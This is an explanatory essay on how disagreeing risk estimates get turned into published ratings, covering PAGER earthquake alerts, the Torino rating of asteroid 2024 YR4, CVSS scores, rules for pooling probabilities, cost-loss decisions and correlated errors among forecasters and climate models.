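The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs PAGER, an automated system that produces one estimate of deaths and another of economic losses, generally within 30 minutes of an earthquake. Duty seismologists previously relied mainly on experience and intuition to decide whom to alert. According to USGS's *PAGER* (2010), the system maps the shaking from the earthquake's location and magnitude, adding instrument readings and residents' reports where available. It then counts the people exposed to each intensity of shaking and applies loss models for that country, because the same shaking kills more people where buildings are weak.

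| Level | Estimated deaths | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | under $1 million |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million to under $100 million |
| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million to under $1 billion |
| Red | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more |

PAGER's overall alert is the higher of its two levels, one for deaths and one for economic losses. USGS illustrates this with the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, which killed 486 people. PAGER would have given orange for deaths and red for economic losses, so the overall alert would have been red. Someone who saw only the red might have expected more than a thousand deaths. The two levels did not contradict each other because they measured different kinds of harm. Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues (2011) explain in *Earthquake impact scale* that deaths usually drive the response where buildings collapse easily, while financial losses often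 drive it where construction is earthquake-resistant.

PAGER also publishes the likelihood of the other levels, in a chart beside the colour. Suppose the central estimate is 60 deaths, which is yellow, but the actual number could easily be 4.5 times as high or as low. If this factor is one standard deviation of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chart will show about 63% for yellow, 34% for orange and 3% for red. With a factor of only 1.5, yellow would be about 90%. Both alerts are yellow, but an aid agency that saw the first chart might put a team on standby. USGS warns that when green and yellow have comparable likelihoods, the model can hardly distinguish between them.

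USGS's *LossPAGER Product Documentation* lists separate charts for deaths and economic losses among the files for each alert, so the product still includes the uncertainty. Wald and colleagues defend issuing a colour before accurate estimates are available, arguing that waiting for them could make the losses worse. USGS revises the alert as more readings arrive.

In a presentation covering September 2010 to December 2025, USGS counted 10,513 final alerts, of which 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. It reported an accuracy of 95%, mainly for separating earthquakes with little or no impact from serious ones. But about 96% of the final alerts were green, so a system that always showed green would have matched nearly all of them. A more useful test would check whether the percentages in the charts are calibrated, especially for the 450 alerts above green, because overall accuracy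 doesn't measure calibration.

The charts also cover only PAGER's own uncertainty, so they would not show it if Hazus, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) loss model, gave a much higher estimate. Hazus is far more detailed than PAGER but takes two to five hours, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for PAGER. *A domestic earthquake impact alert protocol* (2020) describes a combined product for US earthquakes that draws on the strengths of both.

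### The Torino Scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Torino Scale gives an asteroid a whole number based on its chance of hitting Earth and the damage it could do. Level 3 requires at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. Borzych, applying the scale to the asteroid 2024 YR4, takes this to mean an object more than about 50 metres across. Level 3 also merits attention from the public and officials if the possible encounter is less than ten years away.

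The estimates from NASA, ESA and NEODyS differed throughout, but the effect of these differences on the rating depended little on their size.

| Date | NASA | ESA | NEODyS | Largest gap | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | slightly higher | slightly higher | about 0.01 points | 0 for NASA, 1 for the others |
| Around 21 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 0.49 points | 1 |
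| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.8 points | 3 |

The smallest gap was the only one that split the rating, because it fell across a threshold. The largest gap didn't affect the rating, since all three estimates were well above 1%. In January, ESA's figure was just below 1%, and one more observation could have put ESA at level 3 while NASA was still at level 1. This helps explain why the centres agreed that month to cross 1% together. Each centre kept its own method. Borzych reports that Japan's space agency, using separate software, found similar but slightly lower probabilities.

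The centres gave less weight to observatories that reported no error estimates and excluded positions that relied on outdated star catalogues. In their joint account, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), the three centres report that they also exchanged orbits and compared the regions where each thought the asteroid might be. Their results agreed closely even though their methods differed.

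*A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) later tested how much these choices matter by calculating the asteroid's orbit from the same observations with different weights. With the data available on 7 and 8 February, the standard weights predicted later observations better than the new scheme did. By 20 February, with more observations over a longer period, the difference was negligible. Reasonable disagreements about weighting therefore mattered most when there was little data, which was also when the public was waiting for a rating.

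Some evidence was too weak to count. In September 2016, a telescope in Arizona photographed part of the sky, including the place where the asteroid would have been if it were heading for an impact in 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that several people searched the images and found nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to see, so the images did not meet the formal conditions for ruling out an impact. Someone could reasonably have treated them as weak evidence against an impact and held a lower estimate than the official one.

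#### Why the probability rose and then fell

The impact probability reached 3.1% even though the asteroid was never going to hit Earth. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) explains that new observations shrink the region where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. We can picture this region as a line, with the asteroid equally likely to be anywhere along it. If Earth covers a hundredth of the line, the chance of impact is 1%. If new observations cut the line to a third of its length and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

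The peak estimate of 3.1% rested on very little new data. A full moon had stopped observations for about a week, and Scientific American reported that the estimate stood at 2.6% before two telescopes resumed tracking on 15 February. NASA added one measurement from each telescope and published the 3.1% figure on 18 February. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% after another night of observations. NASA's last figure in February was 0.004%. ESA put the chance at 0.001%, and its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reported that the asteroid had dropped from level 3 to level 0. According to Faggioli and colleagues, a 2032 impact was formally ruled out on 8 March.

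#### What the official notices left out

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, notifies the United Nations when an asteroid larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a single probability of 1.3% and attributed it to all three centres, although ESA published 1.2% the same day. That difference was trivial, but IAWN still reported single figures when the gaps were larger. Its *Final Notification* (2025) gave the peak as 3.1% and omitted the other centres' 2.8% and 2.3%. It attributed the final 0.004% to all three centres, although ESA's figure was a quarter of that. Both of the notification's figures matched NASA's.

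These omissions mattered little to a government deciding what to do. The more important uncertainty was how the probability would change, which the January notice did cover. It said the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent by the time the asteroid faded from view, but would more likely fall below 1%. Farnocchia had simulated future observations to see how the estimate might develop. Readers could tell from the notice that the rating was provisional, which they could not have learned from "level 3" or "1.3%" alone.

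Space agencies also used the level to prompt discussion, not as an automatic trigger. By late January the asteroid had met all the thresholds for planning a deflection mission: a possible impact within 50 years, a probability above 1% and a size above 50 metres. On 5 February the international group responsible for such missions decided it was too early to recommend one, since better data would arrive by May and waiting would do little harm. IAWN was similarly careful as the probability fell. It dated the fall below 1% to 21 February, a day later than Borzych does, and kept monitoring before it sent the final notice on 24 February.

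The rating also did not show the uncertainty about the asteroid's size. In January, astronomers thought it was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, and at the lower end it would have been too small for level 3. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the estimate to about 60 metres, give or take 7.

The Torino Scale also leaves out harm that doesn't come from hitting Earth. When the asteroid dropped to level 0, NASA still gave it a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon. Micheli and colleagues note that debris from such an impact could have threatened spacecraft orbiting the Earth or the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports observations from February 2026 showing that the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 km. The study also rules out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years.

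### CVSS scores for software flaws

A score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is calculated from answers to a fixed list of questions about a flaw, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account or help from a user, and how badly an attack would damage the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. Each answer has a number. In version 3.1, if the flaw's effects stay within the vulnerable component, a formula uses these numbers to calculate an impact part and an exploitability part. The score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

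Two analysts can use the same formula correctly and get different ratings. Suppose a flaw is easy to exploit over a network, needs no help from a user and gives the attacker complete control. The impact part of its score is 5.87. If the attacker needs no account, the exploitability part is 3.89 and the score is 9.8, or "critical". If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the exploitability part falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, or "high". A vendor might know that the affected page is always behind a login, while an outside analyst with only a short public description might assume that it isn't.

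For years, the US National Vulnerability Database often showed two different severity scores for the same flaw, one from the organisation that reported it, which may be the vendor, and one from the database's own analysts. Neither score replaced the other. A security team that saw 9.8 beside 8.8 had a reason to compare the individual answers behind the scores and find where they differed.

In April 2026, NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter had already provided one (NIST, 2026). It could no longer keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Its analysts processed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. NIST described the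 change as a way to reduce duplicated effort, and users can still request a separate score for a particular flaw.

If the two scores nearly always agreed, producing the second was a poor use of scarce analysts' time, but without it nobody can tell whether a particular flaw is one of the exceptions. Vendors usually know their own software best, though they also have a commercial reason to prefer a lower score, and an outside score was a check on that. When a flaw now has a single score of 8.8, that doesn't mean a second scorer agreed.

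### Which systems hide, keep or never measure disagreement?

| System | What happens to disagreement | Where a reader might still find it |
|---|---|---|
| Met Office matrix | Hidden, because forecasters settle on one likelihood before marking the cell | The written part of the warning, if forecasters mention it |
| Extreme Forecast Index | Hidden, because one average can describe both agreement and a split | Shift of Tails and the full ensemble |
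| Hurricane cone | Never measured, because the width comes from past errors | The separate forecasts of each model |
| PAGER | Kept, as the likelihood of each level, but only for one system's estimates | The charts beside the colour |
| Torino Scale | Hidden in the level and in IAWN's notices | The centres' own websites |
| CVSS | Kept if two organisations have scored the flaw, but no longer measured for many new flaws | Both scores, or a request to NIST for a second one |

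Hiding disagreement is less serious than never measuring it, because a journalist or an official can ask for estimates that already exist, and the service can publish them later without new research. That is how the three probabilities for 2024 YR4 became useful evidence about the rating. When only one analyst has examined a software flaw, there is no second opinion to recover.

The asteroid centres' situation is the closest match to the town's, since they were separate organisations with different probabilities for the same event. They went through the data together until their estimates were close enough to give the same level. That took about a week, and the possible impact was nearly eight years away. The duty officer has to publish tonight and may need to combine 1%, 10% and 40% without finding out why they differ.

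## How much does the rating depend on the way estimates are combined?

Depending on the pooling rule, the duty officer's estimates of 1%, 10% and 40% can give any of the town's four levels.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | smallest estimate | 1% | Low |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × o₂ × o₃)^(1/3), converted back to a probability | 8.3% | Moderate |
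| Median | middle estimate | 10% | Moderate |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3 | 17% | High |
| Maximum | largest estimate | 40% | Severe |

Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or o = p/(1 − p). The three estimates have odds of 0.0101, 0.111 and 0.667. Their product is 0.000748, and its cube root is 0.0908, which converts back to a probability of 8.3% using p = o/(1 + o). Statisticians call this rule the geometric or logarithmic pool, and the arithmetic mean the linear pool.

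If the town switched from the median to the mean, its rating would rise from moderate to high without any new information about the river.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the officer rates each estimate first, numbering the levels from 1 for low to 4 for severe. The estimates become 1, 2 and 4, which average 2.3 and round to "moderate", whereas averaging the probabilities first gives "high". Rating first can also produce the higher result. Estimates of 5%, 5% and 30% have levels 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.7 and round to "high", but the mean probability is 13.3%, which is "moderate". The results differ because converting estimates to levels discards the distance between them, and the steps between levels are unequal in probability.

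The minimum, the maximum and the median of an odd number of estimates avoid this problem because each is one of the estimates, and a higher estimate never gets a lower level. With an even number, the median averages the middle two, so the order can matter again.

### When is each rule right?

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on what the numbers represent and how their sources are related. The arithmetic mean is correct when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. For example, if the services disagree only because each assumes a different setting for an upstream sluice gate, and the three settings are equally likely, the chance of a flood is the mean of their estimates, 17%.

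The mean also keeps probabilities consistent when somebody divides an event into parts. Suppose the services split their flood probabilities into minor and severe floods:

- The 1% service gives 0.9% and 0.1%.
- The 10% service gives 5% and 5%.
- The 40% service gives 10% and 30%.

The mean is 5.3% for a minor flood and 11.7% for a severe one, which add up to the original 17%. With the geometric pool, the total chance of a flood falls from 8.3% to 6.9%, just because the services reported three outcomes instead of two.

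The geometric pool preserves the effect of new evidence. Suppose a gauge shows a reading that is 2.5 times as likely before a flood as before a dry day, so every service multiplies its odds by 2.5. The geometric pool gives 18.5% whether the officer pools the old estimates and then updates the result or waits for the services to update and then pools. The mean gives 34% (severe on the town's scale) if the officer pools first and 29% (high) if the services update first.

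The two rules are also sensitive to different kinds of extreme estimate. If the lowest service changed its estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would hardly move, but the geometric pool would fall from 8.3% to 1.9%, which is "low". That is reasonable if the service can tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, but few forecasters of rare events have enough of a record to show that they can. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric pool zero, whatever the other estimates were.

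Outliers have little effect on the median because it is the middle value when the estimates are ranked. If the service with the highest estimate raised it from 40% to 90%, the median would stay at 10%, but the mean would rise to 34%. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) describes the median as a robust way to combine forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes a compromise that drops some forecasts before averaging the rest. With three estimates, dropping the highest and lowest leaves the median.

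Taking the median protects the town from a service with a broken model, but it also discards the warning if the service with the highest estimate is the only one with a reading from the upstream gauge. The median is the same in both cases, so the officer needs to find out why an estimate is extreme before relying on the median.

### Why do some forecasters push the pooled value further out?

All five rules in the table give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads in two flips, and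 the right answer is 3/4, even though the experts' reports are the same.

Moving a pooled probability further from the middle is known as extremizing. A common method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

pooled log-odds = γ × average of the estimates' log-odds

When γ = 1, this is the geometric pool. For the two flips, γ should be about 1.58. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved forecasting tournament scores.

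There is also a mathematical reason to expect averages to be too cautious. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of different forecasts is always sub-optimal, even if each forecast makes proper use of its own information. Suppose two services are both calibrated, their forecasts vary equally from day to day, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Averaging cancels some of the variation, so the average has only 75% of each service's variance, but its covariance with floods is the same. The best simple correction is therefore to multiply the average's distance from the long-run frequency of floods by 1/0.75, or about 1.33. An average 10 points above that frequency would be raised to about 13 points above it.

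For rare events, the result depends heavily on which probability the estimate is stretched away from. The formula with γ stretches away from 50%, so a γ of 1.5 lowers the town's 8.3% to 2.7%, which is "low". But Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving away from the long-run average. Suppose the river floods on 1% of the days for which the services issue special forecasts. Relative to that average, 8.3% is already evidence for a flood, and the same γ raises it to 21%, which is "high". An officer who copied the usual formula from forecasting tournaments would move the estimate in the wrong direction here.

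The extreme case is fully independent evidence. According to Tammet and colleagues, odds multiply if the estimates are calibrated, start from the same prior probability and rest on evidence that is independent given the outcome. For three services the rule is:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃) / (prior odds)²

The division removes the extra copies of the prior that the three estimates contain. With a prior of 1%, the pooled probability is 88%, more than twice the highest estimate, because the 1% estimate adds no evidence and the other two both add evidence for a flood. With a prior of 10%, the 10% estimate adds no evidence, and the pooled probability is 5.7%. These figures would be badly wrong if the services shared a rainfall forecast, because the formula would count the same evidence more than once.

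How far to move a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1 depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters who hold different amounts of information, and finds that a small move is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to harm it, though it isn't guaranteed to help on any particular question.

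The argument also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites research showing that the linear pool is on average not extreme enough, but according to the review *Forecast combinations*, the pool may stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident and similar to one another. Extremizing would make that overconfidence worse. The 2017 paper also quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do as well as more elaborate methods, or better.

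### What does a maximum assume?

Some officials would publish the highest estimate to be safe. Tammet and colleagues show that the higher of two probabilities is the chance that at least one of the events happens when one event contains the other. If a riverside path has a 40% chance of flooding, and the high street has a 1% chance and floods only when the path does, the chance that at least one floods is 40%. The town's services are all estimating the same flood, so this doesn't justify using their highest estimate as its probability.

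A town that always takes the maximum is treating false alarms as nearly harmless. Its rating also tends to rise as more services are added, even if the river doesn't change. Suppose that on a day with little danger, each service has a 10% chance of wrongly giving an estimate of 30% or more, independently of the others. A town that takes the maximum of three services' estimates would issue a false "severe" rating on 27% of such days. With ten services, it would issue one on 65% of them.

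Warning too often can do only modest harm if the forecasts are good. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) simulated heat warnings for a million days, penalising both misses and false alarms. A forecaster who followed the official probability thresholds had an average penalty of 0.0333. One with the same information who used lower thresholds, and so warned too often, averaged 0.0350, about 5% worse. One who followed the official thresholds but had much poorer information averaged 0.0984. However, the cautious forecaster lowered the thresholds only somewhat, and taking the maximum of many estimates could lead to far more false alarms.

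If a missed flood would be much worse than a false alarm, the town can lower its threshold for action without changing its best estimate of the probability. Residents can then see how cautious the town is being, and that doesn't depend on how many services it consults.

### How did a pooled forecast perform in practice?

Every week, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from dozens of research teams into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble with the individual models on forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. The comparison covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021.

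Each team submitted 23 quantiles, such as the number of deaths it was 95% sure would not be exceeded. The Hub at first took the mean of the submissions at each quantile, then switched to the median in late July 2020, after seven weeks.

The researchers measured error relative to a baseline forecast that set each week's deaths equal to the last reported figure. A score of 1 meant the error was the same as the baseline's, and lower scores were better.

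| Forecast | Relative error | Share of outcomes inside its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Second-best single model | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble only narrowly beat the best model, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. A health department that picked the middle-ranking model would have had a relative error of about 0.89. The ensemble was also the only forecast whose 50% and 95% intervals both had close to the right coverage, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

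The combined forecast ranked first for a particular state and week less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than 75% of the time. For an agency that has to publish every week, avoiding bad forecasts probably matters more than occasionally having the best one.

The ensemble did worst when the outbreak was changing quickly. It tended to predict too few deaths as waves rose and too many as they fell, and pooling could not remove this error because most of the models shared it. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

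These results are good evidence for combining forecasts, but they don't show that the median is better than the mean, because the Hub used the two rules at different times. The researchers tested more complex combinations, which were modestly more accurate but less consistent. They had thousands of outcomes to learn from, which the town lacks.

### When nobody predicts the average

Suppose one service forecasts 20 mm of rain tomorrow and another forecasts 60 mm, each with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and the officer trusts them equally. The linear pool has a mean of 40 mm, an amount that both services consider very unlikely.

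The pool's variance has the same two parts as it did for the temperature models that differed by 4°C:

pooled variance = average of the services' variances + average squared distance of their means from the pooled mean

The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. Both means are 20 mm from the pooled mean, so the variance between the forecasts is 20² = 400. The total variance is 425, of which 94% comes from disagreement between the forecasts. The standard deviation is about 20.6 mm.

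The summary "40 mm, give or take 20.6" is correct but could easily mislead. A reader who assumed a bell curve would expect a 19% chance of 35 to 45 mm of rain. In the pooled forecast, that chance is about 0.1%, because both services expect rainfall well outside that range. If the town's drains can cope with 50 mm, the bell curve gives a 31% chance that they will overflow, but the pooled forecast gives 49%, because nearly all of the wetter forecast is above 50 mm.

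Averaging the quantiles, as the Forecast Hub did at first, would be even more misleading here. It gives a mean of 40 mm with a standard deviation of only 5 mm, a confident forecast of something neither service expects. With just two forecasts, taking the median of each quantile gives the same result. The Hub's method works better when many forecasts cluster around a common centre.

Separating the two parts of the variance can also show what to do about the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to divide the spread of an AI weather ensemble between uncertainty about the observations and uncertainty in the model's forecasting step. Uncertainty about the observations accounted for 13% of the variance one day ahead and 4% by day ten. When the researchers withheld data from an important satellite instrument,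 the observation part rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the model part changed by no more than about 10%. This suggests that the formula did separate the two sources of uncertainty. In the rain example, the officer would learn more by asking why the services disagree than by asking either to refine its forecast.

### When should someone act?

A pooled probability doesn't determine what anybody should do. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain a simple rule, which *GenCast* (2023) traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose that protecting a building costs C, and that doing so avoids a loss of L if there is a flood. If the chance of a flood is p, the owner expects to lose pL by doing nothing. Protection is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or:

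p > C/L

L should include only the loss that the action would prevent. If flood barriers save half of a shop's £16,000 of stock, L is £8,000.

In this example, the pooling rule determines whether the owner should put up the barriers. With a cost of 1 and an avoidable loss of 8, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. The town's mean estimate of 17% gives an expected loss of 1.36, so the owner should put them up. The median of 10% gives an expected loss of 0.8, so the owner shouldn't. The geometric pool leads to the same decision as the median.

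A wrong choice costs this owner little, though. If the true chance is 17%, doing nothing costs an extra 0.36 on average, and if it is 10%, acting costs an extra 0.2. Owners whose cost-to-loss ratio is below 8.3% should act under all three rules, and those above 17% should not act under any of them, so the choice between mean, median and geometric pool matters only to owners in between.

Taggart and Wilke express the same rule in terms of mistakes. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss, the threshold is F/(F + M). In their example of an imaginary river town, residents consider a false alarm as bad as a miss when the water would only flood a causeway, so the threshold is 50%. They consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm when the water would close the primary school, and four times as bad when it would breach a levee and cut off a third of the town. The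 thresholds are then 25% and 20%, so the worst flood justifies a warning at the lowest probability.

A single level can't serve people with different ratios. A warehouse with a ratio of 20% should leave its stock where it is if the chance is 17% and move it if the chance is 28%, but the town's published level is "high" in both cases. Users need the probability itself unless their ratio is at a boundary of the published band or outside it.

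In weather forecasting, the choice between an ensemble and a single forecast can matter a lot. Palmer and Richardson compared ECMWF's ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast for summer rain over Europe in 2014. They scored value on a scale from 0, for knowing only the long-run frequency of rain, to 1, for a perfect forecast. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. The single forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios, who would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency. In tests by Almeida and colleagues, the greatest value any user could get from a single AI forecast of unusually high or low conditions had fallen to 0.07 by day ten, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble.

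### Are risk matrices worse than guessing?

The examples so far assume that every flood does the same damage. When severity also varies, many organisations use a matrix of likelihood and impact, which adds another way for the method of combining estimates to change the rating.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that risk matrices were widely used but little research had checked whether they improved decisions. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) summarises his objections: matrices have poor resolution and ambiguous inputs and outputs, lead people to spend resources in the wrong places, and can rate smaller risks above larger ones.

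The last of these is the most serious. Cox used a two-by-two matrix in which a hazard is "high" if both its frequency and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5. Suppose also that more severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
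|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B is the larger risk but has the lower rating. With these numbers, the same is true of every pair of "medium" and "low" hazards, so anyone who chose between them by colour would do worse than by tossing a coin. The underlying pattern, in which more harmful events are rarer, is common because societies work hardest to prevent those events. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a US military standard gives the smaller of two fuel-leak risks the higher rating.

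Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. Even so, the matrix put the real infections in a sensible order, with every "medium" infection riskier than every "low" one. The categories were very coarse, though, with risks rated "low" differing by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers found reversed ratings only after adding four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the fault is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Because they tested only one set of infections, we can't tell from their results how common the fault is elsewhere.

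Another reply is that much of the criticism concerns matrices with numerical scales. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have paid little attention to the merits and faults of matrices with verbal categories, or to how people use any kind of matrix. In their experiments with 2,699 people, a matrix was not always better than plain text. Readers understood a matrix better when its axis labels showed how steeply the values rose, for example 1, 5, 25 instead of 1, 2, 3.

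Taggart and Wilke accept the core of Cox's argument and change the matrix. They begin their criticism of existing designs by comparing two forecasts under a rule that a category triggers a warning only if its probability is at least 10%. The first forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. A matrix that treats the categories separately issues a warning only for the second, milder forecast, even though the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather.

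They solve this by defining each column as "this bad or worse" and having forecasters mark a likelihood in every column. The highest resulting colour becomes the warning. This also removes the limitation of the single mark on the Met Office's grid. In the new matrix, a colour means that the chance of at least that much harm has passed the point where the community wants a warning, instead of standing for likelihood multiplied by severity. This applies the cost–loss rule to each column.

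The officer would still have to choose a pooling rule for each column if three services disagreed. If each service filled in its own matrix and the town published the highest colour, the town would be using the maximum again, and false alarms would increase with every service it added.

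## When does agreement between estimates show that they are reliable?

Suppose the town's three services had all put the chance of a flood at 40%. Almost any pooling rule would then give "severe", and the duty officer would probably feel surer of that rating than if only one service had reported. How much surer the officer should be depends on whether the services tend to make the same mistakes.

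### The effective number of estimates

Take n estimates of tomorrow's peak river level. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average's error comes from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the average's error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

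The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates, which is how many independent estimates would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Sixteen estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent estimates. As the number of estimates grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

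| Estimates | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Averaging reduces only the error that the estimates don't share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) splits each error into a part common to all the estimates and a part specific to one. If each river forecast has a typical error of 1 metre and half of the error variance is shared, the average of sixteen forecasts has a typical error of 0.73 metres, compared with 0.25 metres if the errors were independent.

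The spread among the forecasts reflects only the individual part of their errors. If the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and each service stayed equally accurate, the services would agree more closely, with the typical spread falling from 0.71 to 0.32 metres, but the error of their average would rise from 0.73 to 0.95 metres. The spread would then be much smaller than the error, whereas the two match in a calibrated ensemble.

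The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose the river floods on 10% of days like this one, so a service that forecasts a 40% chance has evidence that multiplies the odds of a flood by 6. If the evidence follows a bell curve and is equally correlated between each pair of services, the officer should multiply the odds by 6 raised to the power of the effective number. Three forecasts of 40% imply a 96% chance of a flood if their evidence is independent, 62% if the correlation is 0.5, and 40% if they all rely on the same evidence.

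The formula assumes that the estimates are equally accurate and equally correlated. It also leaves out any constant bias that the services share, which averaging can't remove.

### How errors become correlated

The simplest cause of shared errors is shared data, as when all three services rely on one rainfall forecast. Shared code can also cause them, since a mistake in a formula for how fast soil absorbs rain will affect every model that uses the formula.

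Forecasters who read one another's estimates can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 15 language models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Teams of copies of the same model answered separately, then saw their teammates' answers and revised their own. Three rounds reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93%, but the error that teammates shared hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Someone who saw only the final answers might mistake their near-unanimity for strong evidence.

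Discussion can still help when the participants know different things, as it did for the asteroid centres. A survey of AI forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it, so it's worth recording each estimate before anyone sees the others.

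### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have studied shared code in unusual detail, because warming projections often average results from dozens of models from different institutes. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the main international comparisons. Institutes often copy an existing model, sometimes another institute's, and develop it under a new name, so users may assume it is independent. A later presentation of the work (Kuma et al., 2023) sorted the models into 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties.

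Shared errors can greatly weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 climate quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature. They mapped where each model's results were too high or too low, then measured how similar the error maps were. After they removed the pattern of error common to all the models, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. When they kept the common pattern in, one of their two methods gave only three to four.

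The lower figure is more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust the average, because an error common to all the models makes the average wrong too. Even three to four may be too high, because that method uses the whole table of correlations and tends to give higher numbers than the formula above. With the common error included, the average correlation between two models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. At a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives 2.4.

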